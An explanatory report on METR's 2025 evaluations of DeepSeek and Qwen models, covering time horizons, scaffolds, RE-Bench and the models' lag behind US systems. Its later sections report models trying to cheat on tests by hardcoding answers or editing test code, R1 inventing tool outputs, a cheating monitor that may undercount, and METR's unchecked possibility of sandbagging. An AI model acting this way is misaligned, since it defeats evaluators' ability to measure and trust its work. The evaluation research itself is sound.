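# METR's 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models

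## How did METR test the DeepSeek and Qwen models?

In the first half of 2025, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published three evaluations of large language models from two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba (the maker of Qwen). Each evaluation measured how well the models could complete computer tasks on their own and compared them with the leading models from US companies. In all three, the best DeepSeek models were some months behind the US models.

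METR (short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies the most advanced AI agents. It says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of such systems are on track to lose control of them. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no funding from AI companies, though it uses free model access they provide.

The DeepSeek and Qwen models are open-weight, which means the developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. METR therefore needed no help from DeepSeek or Alibaba. METR's *Evaluation reports*, a list running from March 2023 to November 2025, marks only these three evaluations "No company involvement"; all the others were partnerships with the developer. METR says it evaluates models to learn what they can do and to try out arrangements for outside testing of AI companies, but only the first motive applies here.

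Most of METR's tasks are private, because a model that has seen a task in its training data may score higher than its ability warrants. Running the tests on DeepSeek's own service would have meant sending DeepSeek the tasks. For its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results*, METR used a third-party host, Fireworks, to keep the tasks out of DeepSeek's training data. In June it accessed all six models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts. One drawback of avoiding DeepSeek's service was that DeepSeek had not specified how that service handled function calling (the format in which a model asks for a tool), so METR had V3 write its commands as marked blocks of code instead.

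### The three reports

METR published the first report on 12 February 2025. It covered DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model released on 26 December 2024. METR's *DeepSeek-R1 Evaluation Results* followed on 5 March. R1, released on 20 January, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers.

Later in March, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) described in full the method METR had been using. The third report, published on 27 June, covered six models. Four were DeepSeek's V3 and R1, which METR had tested before, and their updated versions V3-0324 and R1-0528, named for their release dates of 24 March and 28 May 2025. The other two were older Alibaba models, Qwen2-72B from June 2024 and Qwen2.5-72B from September 2024.

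### The tasks and the human times

In each task, the model gets written instructions, some starting files and a computer to work on, and a program scores the result. The tasks focus on cyberattacks, AI research, general software engineering and the skills a model would need to copy itself to new machines and keep running there. METR made all the tasks easier than the real activities they represent, so a low score is some evidence that a model is not dangerous, but a high score would not show that it is.

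The V3 and R1 reports used tasks that take a person between 5 minutes and 8 hours. By June, METR was using three sets of tasks. HCAST has multi-step tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, RE-Bench has long AI research problems, and SWAA has software questions that a person answers in seconds. Kwa and colleagues give examples of how long these tasks take a person. Picking out the shell script from four file names takes 3 seconds, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and rewriting a trading program to run about thirty times faster on a graphics processor takes 8 hours.

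METR measured task lengths by timing professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who had about five years of experience on average. They worked on the same machines and with the same resources as the models. In the DeepSeek tests, they could also browse the web but not use AI tools. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which is less distorted by a single very slow run than an ordinary mean is. Where nobody with the right expertise was available, METR estimated the time, as it did for 18 of the tasks in the R1 report.

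METR discards failed attempts when it calculates these human times, which tends to make long tasks look shorter than they are. The people it timed were also new to each problem, so a "one-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer an hour. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some repairs to METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81.

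### Turning a model into an agent

A language model on its own only produces text. To let it act, METR wraps it in a scaffold, software that runs the model's commands on a computer and feeds back the results. For the DeepSeek and Qwen models it used variants of a scaffold called Triframe, which repeats one loop:

1. The model writes a plan.
2. It proposes six commands, three that follow the plan and three that ignore it, so that the ideas vary.
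3. It rates all six from −2 to 2, twice over.
4. Triframe averages the two ratings, runs the command with the highest average and returns the output.

The loop continues until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. V3 and R1 also had a limit of 10 hours per run.

METR first ran V3 on a simpler scaffold, Modular, which runs one command at a time and had worked well for most leading models. V3 behaved more like a chatbot than an agent and sometimes repeated the same failing action many times. Switching to Triframe improved its performance significantly. METR made this kind of adjustment, called elicitation, on a separate development set of seven task families so that the scaffold would not be tuned to the test itself. R1 did better when METR deleted its earlier chains of thought from the history it saw at each step. METR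 ran the US models in the comparison on whichever scaffold it had found worked well for them, so every result reflects both the model and its scaffold.

Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, so METR ran almost every model at least five times per task in the first two reports and eight times in June. It then converted each score to a pass or a fail, using a threshold of 0.8 out of 1 for every task in the V3 report and a separate threshold for each task in the R1 report. In June METR also used a monitor built on OpenAI's o4-mini to search the transcripts for cheating, such as rewriting the tests that check the answer, and gave runs with cheating a score of zero.

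### From passes and fails to a time horizon

Models fail more often as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% to near 0%, to each model's success rate against the logarithm of human time:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the human time for the task, *p* is the predicted chance of success, and *h* and *β* come from the fit. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* sets how fast success falls each time the task length doubles. Similar tasks form a family, and each task in a family of *n* has a weight of 1/√*n*, so nine variants of one puzzle count as three tasks.

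For example, METR's June figures for R1 were a 50% horizon of 26.9 minutes and an 80% horizon of 4.3 minutes. The published figures don't include the slope, *β*, but it can be calculated from the two horizons. At 80%, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39. Going from 4.3 to 26.9 minutes takes 2.64 doublings, so *β* is 1.39 divided by 2.64, or about 0.53 per doubling. A one-hour task is 1.16 doublings longer than the 50% horizon. Multiplying 1.16 by 0.53 gives 0.61, which the formula converts to a success rate of about 35%. For an eight-hour task, the formula gives about 10%.

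These success rates are calculated from the fitted curve; METR did not report them as observed rates. In a post on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) reported that its fitting procedure had penalized steep slopes until March 2026, which made all the curves a little too shallow and generally lowered the 80% horizons.

METR's method also makes the simplifying assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans adds the same difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 26 AI systems without this assumption. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. The June horizons of all six DeepSeek and Qwen models lie in or just above that range, so the models probably differ less in ability than the ratios of their horizons suggest.

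To estimate uncertainty, METR randomly resamples its data thousands of times, by task family, task and run, and refits the curve each time. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95% of the results. For R1, it ran from 14 to 51 minutes.

A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks a model can complete, based on how long they take people. It is often mistaken for the length of time a model can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks at its 50% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

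### The separate test on AI research

The V3 and R1 reports contained a second evaluation, which asked how much the models could contribute to AI research itself. It used six of the seven RE-Bench problems:

- making a training script run faster without changing what it does
- writing fast code for a graphics processor
- repairing a model whose internal word table someone has scrambled
- building a text model without using division or exponentiation
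- turning the small model GPT-2 into a chatbot
- getting GPT-3.5 to solve programming-contest problems

None of these problems has a simple right answer, so the score measures improvement over a supplied starting solution, which counts as 0. A reference solution, on which an expert spent much longer than eight hours, counts as 1. For comparison, METR collected 71 eight-hour runs from 61 people with professional machine-learning experience, recruited from its staff's contacts, its job applicants and graduate students. They could use AI assistants, unlike the people timed on the other tasks, and averaged 0.64 after eight hours.

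METR ran the models in a scaffold called AIDE, which had done better than Triframe in early trials, and limited each run to 30 minutes. For a one-hour result it kept the better score from two runs, and for a two-hour result it kept the best of four. At that rate, an eight-hour result takes 16 runs and a 16-hour result takes 32. This method, called best-of-k sampling, rewards a model for occasional good attempts. If one run in ten reaches a given score, the best of 16 will reach it about 81% of the time. METR therefore left out the seventh problem, predicting the best settings for a large training run, because a model could score well on it with a lucky guess. METR used the same method for the human scores at 16 and 32 hours, taking the best result from two or four different people.

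Taking the best of sixteen short attempts is different from eight hours of sustained work. METR also put less effort into elicitation on RE-Bench because it had no separate development problems. In June it used RE-Bench only as part of the task set it used to estimate time horizons.

### What changed between the reports

The same model could come out differently from one report to the next, because METR kept revising the test.

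| | V3 report (February) | R1 report (March) | Joint report (June) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 83, including 7 from RE-Bench | 76, including 7 from RE-Bench | 131 from HCAST and RE-Bench, plus SWAA |
| Token budget per run | 2 million | 8 million | 8 million for R1 and R1-0528; 2 million for the others |
| Elicitation | Basic; less time than for other models | Moderate; under a week | About one workday per model |
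| Runs per task | 5 or more, with few exceptions | 5 or more, with few exceptions | 8 (1,048 runs per model, SWAA aside) |

R1 had a larger token budget because it produced chains of thought that METR described as long and rambling, and it could not cut them short even when told that its tokens were running out. In June, METR judged from a preliminary analysis that more tokens would not have helped any of the models much, except perhaps Qwen2.5-72B. METR could not run that model at a higher budget because the hosting service was unreliable.

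METR has since replaced this version of the test. In January 2026, it enlarged the full suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to Inspect, a testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (METR, 2026). Its time horizon estimate for the same model, the November 2023 version of GPT-4, fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. A further update in November 2026 added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The 2025 figures for DeepSeek and Qwen are therefore comparable with METR's other results from that time, but only loosely comparable with its current ones.

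## What could the models do?

In all three reports, the best DeepSeek model had a 50% time horizon of about half an hour, measured by how long tasks take people. The leading US models had longer horizons each time. The two Qwen models, which METR tested only in June, had much shorter ones.

### Time horizons

In February 2025, METR put V3's horizon at slightly over 30 minutes. That was about the same as that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), the first of two models Anthropic released under that name in 2024. V3 did much better than OpenAI's GPT-4o but worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) and OpenAI's o1.

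In March, METR put R1's horizon at slightly over 35 minutes and V3's at slightly under 33. The gap between them was uncertain, because METR had run R1 on slightly more tasks than the other models and had seen a smaller gap on a different selection of tasks. R1 was slightly ahead of o1-preview, an early version of o1, and far behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October). METR estimated that open-weight models at R1's level cost 5 to 28 times less to run than the closed models they matched, depending on the hosting service.

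METR's June figures put all these models on the same scale. The last column gives each model's average task score, out of 1, which does not depend on the conversion to human time.

| Model | Release date | 50% horizon (minutes) | 95% confidence interval | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 7 June 2024 | 2.2 | 0.7–4.7 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19 September 2024 | 5.2 | 2.2–10.8 | 0.36 |
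| DeepSeek-V3 | 26 December 2024 | 18.5 | 8.8–34.7 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | 23.1 | 11.0–41.8 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 26.9 | 13.7–50.6 | 0.52 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | 31.2 | 13.0–63.9 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 9.2 | 4.4–18.1 | 0.41 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 20 June 2024 | 18.2 | 9.3–35.0 | 0.48 |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 22.1 | 11.4–40.1 | 0.49 |
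| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 22 October 2024 | 29.0 | 13.0–58.4 | 0.53 |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 39.2 | 17.8–82.2 | 0.56 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 54.2 | 27.9–89.0 | 0.60 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 92.2 | 46.2–169.4 | 0.65 |

V3 and R1 have shorter horizons here than in March because METR changed the task set. Most of the ranking stayed the same. V3 was still level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), and R1 was still a little ahead of o1-preview. The exception is Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October), which had been far ahead of R1 in March but was now only two minutes ahead. The intervals are wide, though, and the one for R1-0528 contains the estimates for every closed model in the table except GPT-4o and o3.

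The Qwen results are weak evidence of where Alibaba stood in mid-2025, because both models dated from 2024 and METR did not test the newer Qwen3 series. Qwen2.5-72B performed about as well as the original GPT-4, which had a horizon of 5.4 minutes. DeepSeek-V3 came out three months after Qwen2.5-72B and had a horizon more than three times as long, but it is also much larger, with 671 billion parameters compared with 72 billion.

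These horizons are all short by present standards. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, reports that by November 2026 public models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

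### AI research problems

On RE-Bench, METR found that V3, with 8 hours per problem, did about as well as a 24th-percentile human expert in the same time. METR put R1 at the 28th percentile with 16 hours per problem. The two percentiles aren't directly comparable because the time budgets differ, but METR described R1 as marginally ahead. Each model needed 16 hours to do roughly as well as o1 did in one hour.

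R1's result also depended partly on V3. METR used R1 as the main agent but had V3 do the easier job of giving feedback on each attempt, because R1 was slow and its reasoning added little to the feedback. METR did not think this slowness explained R1's low score, since R1 divided its time between generating text and running commands much as other models did.

METR's reports are inconsistent about how the two models rank against older US models. In the summary of the V3 report, METR ranked V3 level with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from March 2024, and very slightly ahead of GPT-4o. In the results section, it ranked V3 below both GPT-4o and "Claude 3". In the R1 report, METR called R1 comparable to GPT-4o in the summary but worse than GPT-4o and Claude 3 in the results. The sentence in R1's results section is identical to the one in V3's except for the model's name, so METR may have copied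 it over. Both models did clearly worse than o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October).

### Why did R1's reasoning add so little?

METR was surprised that R1 did so little better than V3. DeepSeek had trained both from the same base model, and R1's long chains of thought were supposed to make it much more capable. OpenAI's move to reasoning models had brought a larger gain. In the June figures, o1-preview's horizon is more than twice GPT-4o's.

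DeepSeek's own tests did show a large improvement, but only on some kinds of programming. The scores below come from *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's paper on the model, except for the last row, which repeats METR's June horizons. LiveCodeBench and Codeforces use programming-contest problems. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software, and Aider tests how well it edits code.

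| Test | V3 | R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (%) | 36.2 | 65.9 | 38.9 |
| Codeforces (percentile among human contestants) | 58.7 | 96.3 | 20.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified (%) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Aider (%) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 45.3 |
| METR 50% horizon (minutes) | 18.5 | 26.9 | 29.0 |

R1 gained 30 and 38 points on the contest problems but only 7 on SWE-bench Verified and 4 on Aider. Claude's scores suggest that contest results are a poor predictor of performance on longer work. Claude beat only a fifth of human contestants on Codeforces, where R1 beat nearly all of them, but it scored slightly higher than R1 on both SWE-bench Verified and METR's tasks.

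Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek attributed the pattern to having done little reinforcement learning on software engineering, because checking a change to real software takes a long time and slows the training down. R1 learned to reason through this kind of training, in which a model makes many attempts at problems and a program rewards the correct ones. The researchers also wrote that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that it was worse than existing models at producing structured output. An agent in METR's tests had to write commands in the right format and act on the results, so these weaknesses would have mattered there.

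Some of the puzzle may come from the measurement. R1's horizon was only about 6% longer than V3's in March but 46% longer on the larger task set in June. The June difference is hard to interpret because it is in the range of task lengths where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. The average scores avoid that problem. R1's was 0.05 higher than V3's, about half the difference between GPT-4o and o1-preview. This supports METR's view that reasoning helped DeepSeek's models less.

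### How the models failed

METR's staff also read the models' runs and saw some mistakes repeatedly. Besides repeating failed actions, V3 tended to reuse phrases and sentence structures throughout a run. It occasionally made up the output of a command that had returned nothing, or concluded that it knew the solution when it had not reached one. It often made simple arithmetic mistakes, such as misjudging which of two decimal numbers was larger, and so misread the log of its own scores.

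R1 had strong coding and mathematical skills. When it understood a task, it could sometimes write a medium-length program that worked the first time. It was much worse at recovering when something went wrong. It could fail to debug its own code over several attempts, and METR thought it might have done better by starting again. In its chain of thought, it sometimes wrote out a tool call and invented the result. METR had told it to give exactly one command at a time, but it occasionally gave none or several. When it gave several, the scaffold ran only the first.

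These failures fit the benchmark results. METR's tasks take many steps, unlike a contest problem, which needs one good program, so an agent that cannot notice and fix its mistakes will get stuck partway through.

METR suspected that DeepSeek had not trained the models much for this kind of work. Both reports speculated that basic "post-training for agency", or further training to act as an agent, could significantly improve them. Yet at the start of the V3 report, METR speculated that more elicitation, including fine-tuning for agency, would not significantly change its results. METR did not train either model, so both statements are guesses.

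### Memorised answers and cheating

A model can score well on a public benchmark because the questions and answers were in its training data. METR checked for this in V3 using GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. It ran V3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) on the public questions, on versions that o1 had reworded, and on 18 questions that the test's creators had kept private. A model that had memorised the answers should do worse on the reworded and private questions.

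V3 did about as well on the reworded questions and around 10% better on the private ones, and the other two models showed the same pattern. METR concluded that memorisation was unlikely to explain V3's GPQA score and was less likely to have inflated DeepSeek's other published results. The evidence for GPQA is reasonable but thin, because a model might recognise a familiar question in new words, and a 10% difference on only 18 private questions is about two questions. The wider conclusion is weaker because METR did not run this check on any other benchmark.

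In June, METR also counted how often the models tried to cheat. Staff read the transcripts that an automatic monitor had rated at least 8 out of 10 for likelihood of cheating. They found 15 attempts by R1-0528, 10 by V3, 6 by V3-0324, 3 by Qwen2-72B, and 2 each by R1 and Qwen2.5-72B. Even R1-0528 tried to cheat in only about 1.4% of its runs. Most often, an agent wrote the answers to the test cases directly into its submission or changed the testing code after being told not to. None of the attempts earned full marks.

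The real totals may be higher, because METR had told the monitor to give a lower rating whenever it was unsure. Other models cheated too. Earlier that month, in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR had described increasingly clear cases of AI systems trying to get impossibly high scores on its tasks by cheating.

### METR's conclusions about risk

METR wanted to know whether the models could do dangerous things on their own. For both V3 and R1, it found no significant evidence of autonomous abilities beyond those of existing models. It also found no strong evidence that either could carry out cyberattacks, copy itself to new machines, or do general autonomous tasks better than a human expert who spends more than half an hour on them. METR judged from the RE-Bench results that R1 probably could not significantly speed up progress in AI algorithms, and it had reached the same judgement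 about V3. It gave no separate judgement on risk in June, but found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of acting autonomously as the leading models of late 2024.

The comparison with existing models shows only that DeepSeek's models did not pose a new level of danger. The models' many failures on METR's deliberately simplified tasks are more direct evidence of how dangerous the models were.

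That evidence has two weaknesses. METR did not check whether the models were sandbagging (deliberately performing below their ability), and it acknowledged that its tests could not reliably rule this out. It also tested the models as DeepSeek and Alibaba had released them, with limited work on the scaffold, whereas anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. Guo and colleagues themselves warned that fine-tuning could remove R1's safety protections. Someone could also give R1 the agent training that METR thought might make it significantly more capable.

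## How many months behind were they, and how firm is that figure?

METR put V3 six months behind the leading US models and R1 seven months behind. For the models it evaluated in June 2025, METR gave no number of months and only compared them with the leading models of late 2024. The best of the June models, R1-0528, was roughly six or seven months behind, based on METR's data. These figures are rough. Small changes in the scores could reduce R1-0528's lag to about three months, and requiring a higher success rate raises it to as much as eleven.

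### METR's own estimates

In the V3 report, METR wrote that open-weight models had reached the level of the best models from six months earlier. This fits its finding that V3 was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), which Anthropic released just over six months before V3. METR added that open-weight models had previously been much further behind. Its example was DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, which did worse than GPT-4, a model 14 months older, on most benchmarks.

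The seven-month figure in the R1 report is harder to explain because METR did not show how it got that number. The same report places R1 at roughly the level of the leading models of September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. That was four months before R1 came out and less than six months before METR published the report. METR may have kept comparing against Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June), which is exactly seven months older than R1. It may also have averaged its two evaluations, since it ranked R1 with GPT-4o, which is eight months older, on the AI research problems. For the time horizon alone, METR's results support a gap of four months better than one of seven.

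### The lag in METR's June data

METR's June data include a release date and a horizon for every model, and there are two reasonable ways to calculate a lag from them. One is to count from the first closed model with an equal or higher horizon. For R1-0528, which had a horizon of 31.2 minutes, that is o1, which OpenAI had released 5.7 months earlier. The other is to count from the latest record-setting closed model that the DeepSeek model beat. For R1-0528, that is Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October), released 7.2 months earlier.

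METR did not publish the lags below. They follow from its dates and 50% horizons.

| Model | First closed model to match it | Lag (months) | Latest record-setter it beat | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | o1-preview | 3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 3.0 | o1-preview | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 5.0 | o1-preview | 6.3 |
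| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | o1 | 5.7 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 7.2 |

R1 has the smallest lag by either count, and the two later models are further behind. R1-0528's horizon was only 16% longer than R1's, while the longest horizon among closed models rose from 39 minutes (o1) to 92 minutes (o3) over about the same period.

These lags can jump because closed models come out months apart. V3's horizon was 15 seconds longer than that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June). If it had been slightly shorter than Claude's, that Claude model would have been the first closed model to match V3, and the lag would have been 6.2 months instead of 3.5. V3 scored slightly lower than the same Claude model on average task score, 0.474 to 0.477. The other three DeepSeek models rank the same on both measures.

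Qwen2.5-72B is a more extreme case. Its horizon was 5.2 minutes, just short of the 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 18 months earlier. If its horizon had been 12 seconds longer, it would have passed GPT-4, and the first closed model to match it would have been the November 2023 version of GPT-4, released only ten and a half months before Qwen2.5-72B.

### The lag at 80% success

In the V3 and R1 reports, METR found that the models ranked the same at 80% success as at 50%. The rankings differed in June, when R1-0528 had the longest 50% horizon of the four DeepSeek models but the shortest 80% horizon. The table applies the same two counts to the 80% horizons.

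| Model | 80% horizon (minutes) | Lag from first match (months) | Lag from latest record-setter beaten (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 11.2 |

Measured by 80% horizon, R1-0528 was far behind the US models, while V3-0324 was closer to them than it was at 50%. R1-0528 was far behind because its success rate fell unusually slowly as tasks got longer. Its 80% horizon was more than 8 times shorter than its 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were typically 4 to 6 times shorter. R1-0528 may really have been less reliable on easy tasks than its 50% horizon suggests, which would matter to anyone who needs dependable work.

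The 80% figures are less trustworthy because METR had few tasks of the relevant length. Its very short tasks take people at most 30 seconds, and most of the HCAST tasks take more than 4 minutes. R1-0528's 80% horizon of 3.8 minutes falls in that gap, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 11.5 minutes.

Another problem is that the fitted curve has too few parameters to estimate the 50% and 80% horizons separately, as METR (2026) pointed out in a post on the limits of the method. As a result, a model that gets better at long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

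METR later tried fitting one slope to all models instead of a separate slope to each. This version best predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, which suggests that the separate slopes are partly noise. With a common slope, every model's 80% horizon is the same fraction of its 50% horizon, so the lags at the two success rates would be identical. METR ran this comparison on a later task set and did not report a result for R1-0528, but the comparison is still a reason to give the 50% lags more weight than the 80% lags.

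### The distance to o3

Both ways of counting look back from the DeepSeek model, so they take no account of how far ahead the best closed model had moved. In June 2025 the leader was o3, with a horizon about three times as long as R1-0528's:

$$\log_2\left(\frac{92.2}{31.2}\right) \approx 1.56 \text{ doublings}$$

Converting doublings to months requires a rate of progress. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizons of leading models had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At that rate, about seven months per doubling, R1-0528 was 11 months behind o3.

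Progress had probably sped up by then. On the same original task set, METR later estimated a doubling time of 165 days for models released since 2023 and 109 days for those released since 2024. At four months per doubling, the gap to o3 is about 6 months.

These figures are the time DeepSeek would have needed to reach o3's level if it had improved at the same rate as the leading models. OpenAI had released o3 six weeks before R1-0528, so at that rate DeepSeek would have matched o3 about 8 to 12 months after o3's release. DeepSeek's small gain between January and May suggests that it was improving more slowly than the leading models.

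### How certain is the ranking?

The confidence intervals overlap heavily. If the closed models' horizon estimates were exactly right and R1-0528's true horizon were anywhere in its interval of 13 to 64 minutes, its lag behind the first closed model to match it could be from 1.4 to 11.2 months.

That range is too wide, because errors in the models' horizon estimates tend to go in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues explain that tasks of the same length vary a lot in how hard they are for AI. If METR happened to pick hard ones, it would underestimate every model's horizon, and the ranking could stay the same. METR says the uncertainty has usually been about a factor of two in each direction for a single model, and a bit smaller for comparisons between models. It did not publish intervals for the differences between the DeepSeek models and the closed ones.

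Some of those differences are small. V3 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) by 1%, V3-0324 beat o1-preview by 5%, and R1-0528 beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) by 8%. METR advises against reading much into whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best, so these results are best treated as ties. R1-0528's lag would be 7.2 to 8.5 months if it was actually just behind that Claude model, and 3.1 to 5.7 months if it was actually just ahead of o1.

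METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons. V3's and R1's horizons both fell when METR changed the tasks for the June report. The lag changed much less, because it depends on how the models rank, and the closed models' horizons changed too. R1 ranked between o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) in both reports, so its lag was 3.0 to 4.3 months each time.

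A larger change could alter the order. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimates for early versions of GPT-4 fell, but its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Its list of revised estimates includes no DeepSeek or Qwen models, so their places on the newer test are unknown.

The lag also depends on which closed models METR included. Those in the June data all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. If a model from another company, such as Google, had reached R1-0528's level before o1 did, the lag measured from the first closed model to reach that level would be longer than 5.7 months.

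### Did the tests underrate DeepSeek's models?

Several limits of the tests could have made DeepSeek's models look weaker than they were and so overstated their lag. The clearest is that METR spent only about a workday per model on elicitation in June. More work on the scaffold might have raised the scores, as the switch to Triframe had for V3. If R1-0528's time horizon had been more than 26% longer, it would have exceeded o1's, and the first closed model to match it would have been Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its lag from the first match would then have fallen to 3.1 months.

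In the V3 report, METR guessed that more elicitation would change little, though it acknowledged that DeepSeek's own function-calling service might have helped V3 write its commands. It thought further changes to the scaffold might bring out more ability in R1.

The closed models ran on different scaffolds from the DeepSeek models. Kwa and colleagues list Modular for both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Duet for o1-preview, while the DeepSeek models used Triframe. This could bias the lag in either direction, depending on which models had the better-suited scaffold.

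METR's later tests give some idea of how much the setup matters. METR (2026) compared its default scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents for their own models. Neither agent did better than METR's scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. But when METR reran its original tasks on the Inspect framework, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and o3's from 94 minutes to 78. METR took this as reasonable evidence that both models were somewhat sensitive to the scaffold and its prompts. Differences of that size could change DeepSeek's place in the ranking.

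METR also looked at two settings, one of which was temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. METR ran R1 at 1.0 in March, although DeepSeek recommends 0.5 to 0.7. In a footnote to the R1 report, METR said it had found no statistically significant difference between 1.0 and 0.6 on its development tasks. It used 0.6 for both R1 models in June anyway, so temperature is unlikely to explain much of the lag.

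The other setting was the token budget. A budget that was too small would have cut off runs that might have succeeded, making the lag look longer than it was. METR thought this might be a problem only for Qwen2.5-72B, so the 18-month figure for that model may be an overestimate.

Hosting problems are harder to rule out as a cause of some of the lag. An outside company can make mistakes in setting up an open-weight model, which may make it perform worse than it should. METR says it looks for hosts that run open models stably and correctly, but the June report does not describe any comparison between hosts. METR ran the closed models through their developers' own services, so any loss of quality from outside hosting would have affected only the open-weight models and made the lag look longer than it was.

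Unreliable hosts also caused failures that METR could detect. METR excluded about 3% of R1's runs because they timed out, so these did not lower R1's score. It also discarded runs that ended in server errors, and warned that this could inflate a model's score if the agent's own careless actions had caused the error. In that case, R1's true lag would be longer.

METR also did not check whether a model was hiding its ability. If a DeepSeek model did this, the true lag was shorter than it appeared. But METR notes that its tests of o3 had the same weakness, and a closed model that hid its ability would have made the lag look too short.

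### Release dates and what the laboratories already had

All these lags use release dates, which Kwa and colleagues define as the day a laboratory first publicly announced the model. The laboratory has a working model before then. According to its list of reports, METR published its evaluations of o1-preview and o3 on the days OpenAI released them. An evaluation usually takes METR at least one to two weeks, so both models must have existed for some time by then. The delay was longer for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 and released in March 2023, as METR noted in the V3 report.

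In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, counted from training dates instead. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet between 9 and 12 months before the essay, and that DeepSeek had trained V3 in November or December. He concluded that V3 came close to US models that were 7 to 10 months older. The release dates of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and V3 are only 6.2 months apart, because Anthropic took months to release its model after training it, whereas DeepSeek released V3 within weeks.

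Amodei had an interest in the comparison, because his company competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports to China. He also gave only approximate dates for Claude's training. Even so, if closed developers generally wait longer before releasing a model, release dates will understate how far ahead their laboratories are. Release dates are still the right ones for comparing the models the public could download with those it could already use through a closed service.

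## Did later measurements agree, and how has the lag been used in policy debates?

Later measurements also put the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones, by about two to ten months. The longer estimates come mostly from private tests like METR's. People have used a lag of this size to argue for and against both chip export controls and open-weight releases. METR's results support parts of each argument, but they don't show what caused the lag.

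### METR's later measurements

In November 2025, METR tested another leading Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI had released on 6 November. METR added it to its list of time horizons on 19 November. A forum commenter who cited METR's results gave the model's 50% horizon as 58 minutes and its 80% horizon as 15 minutes.

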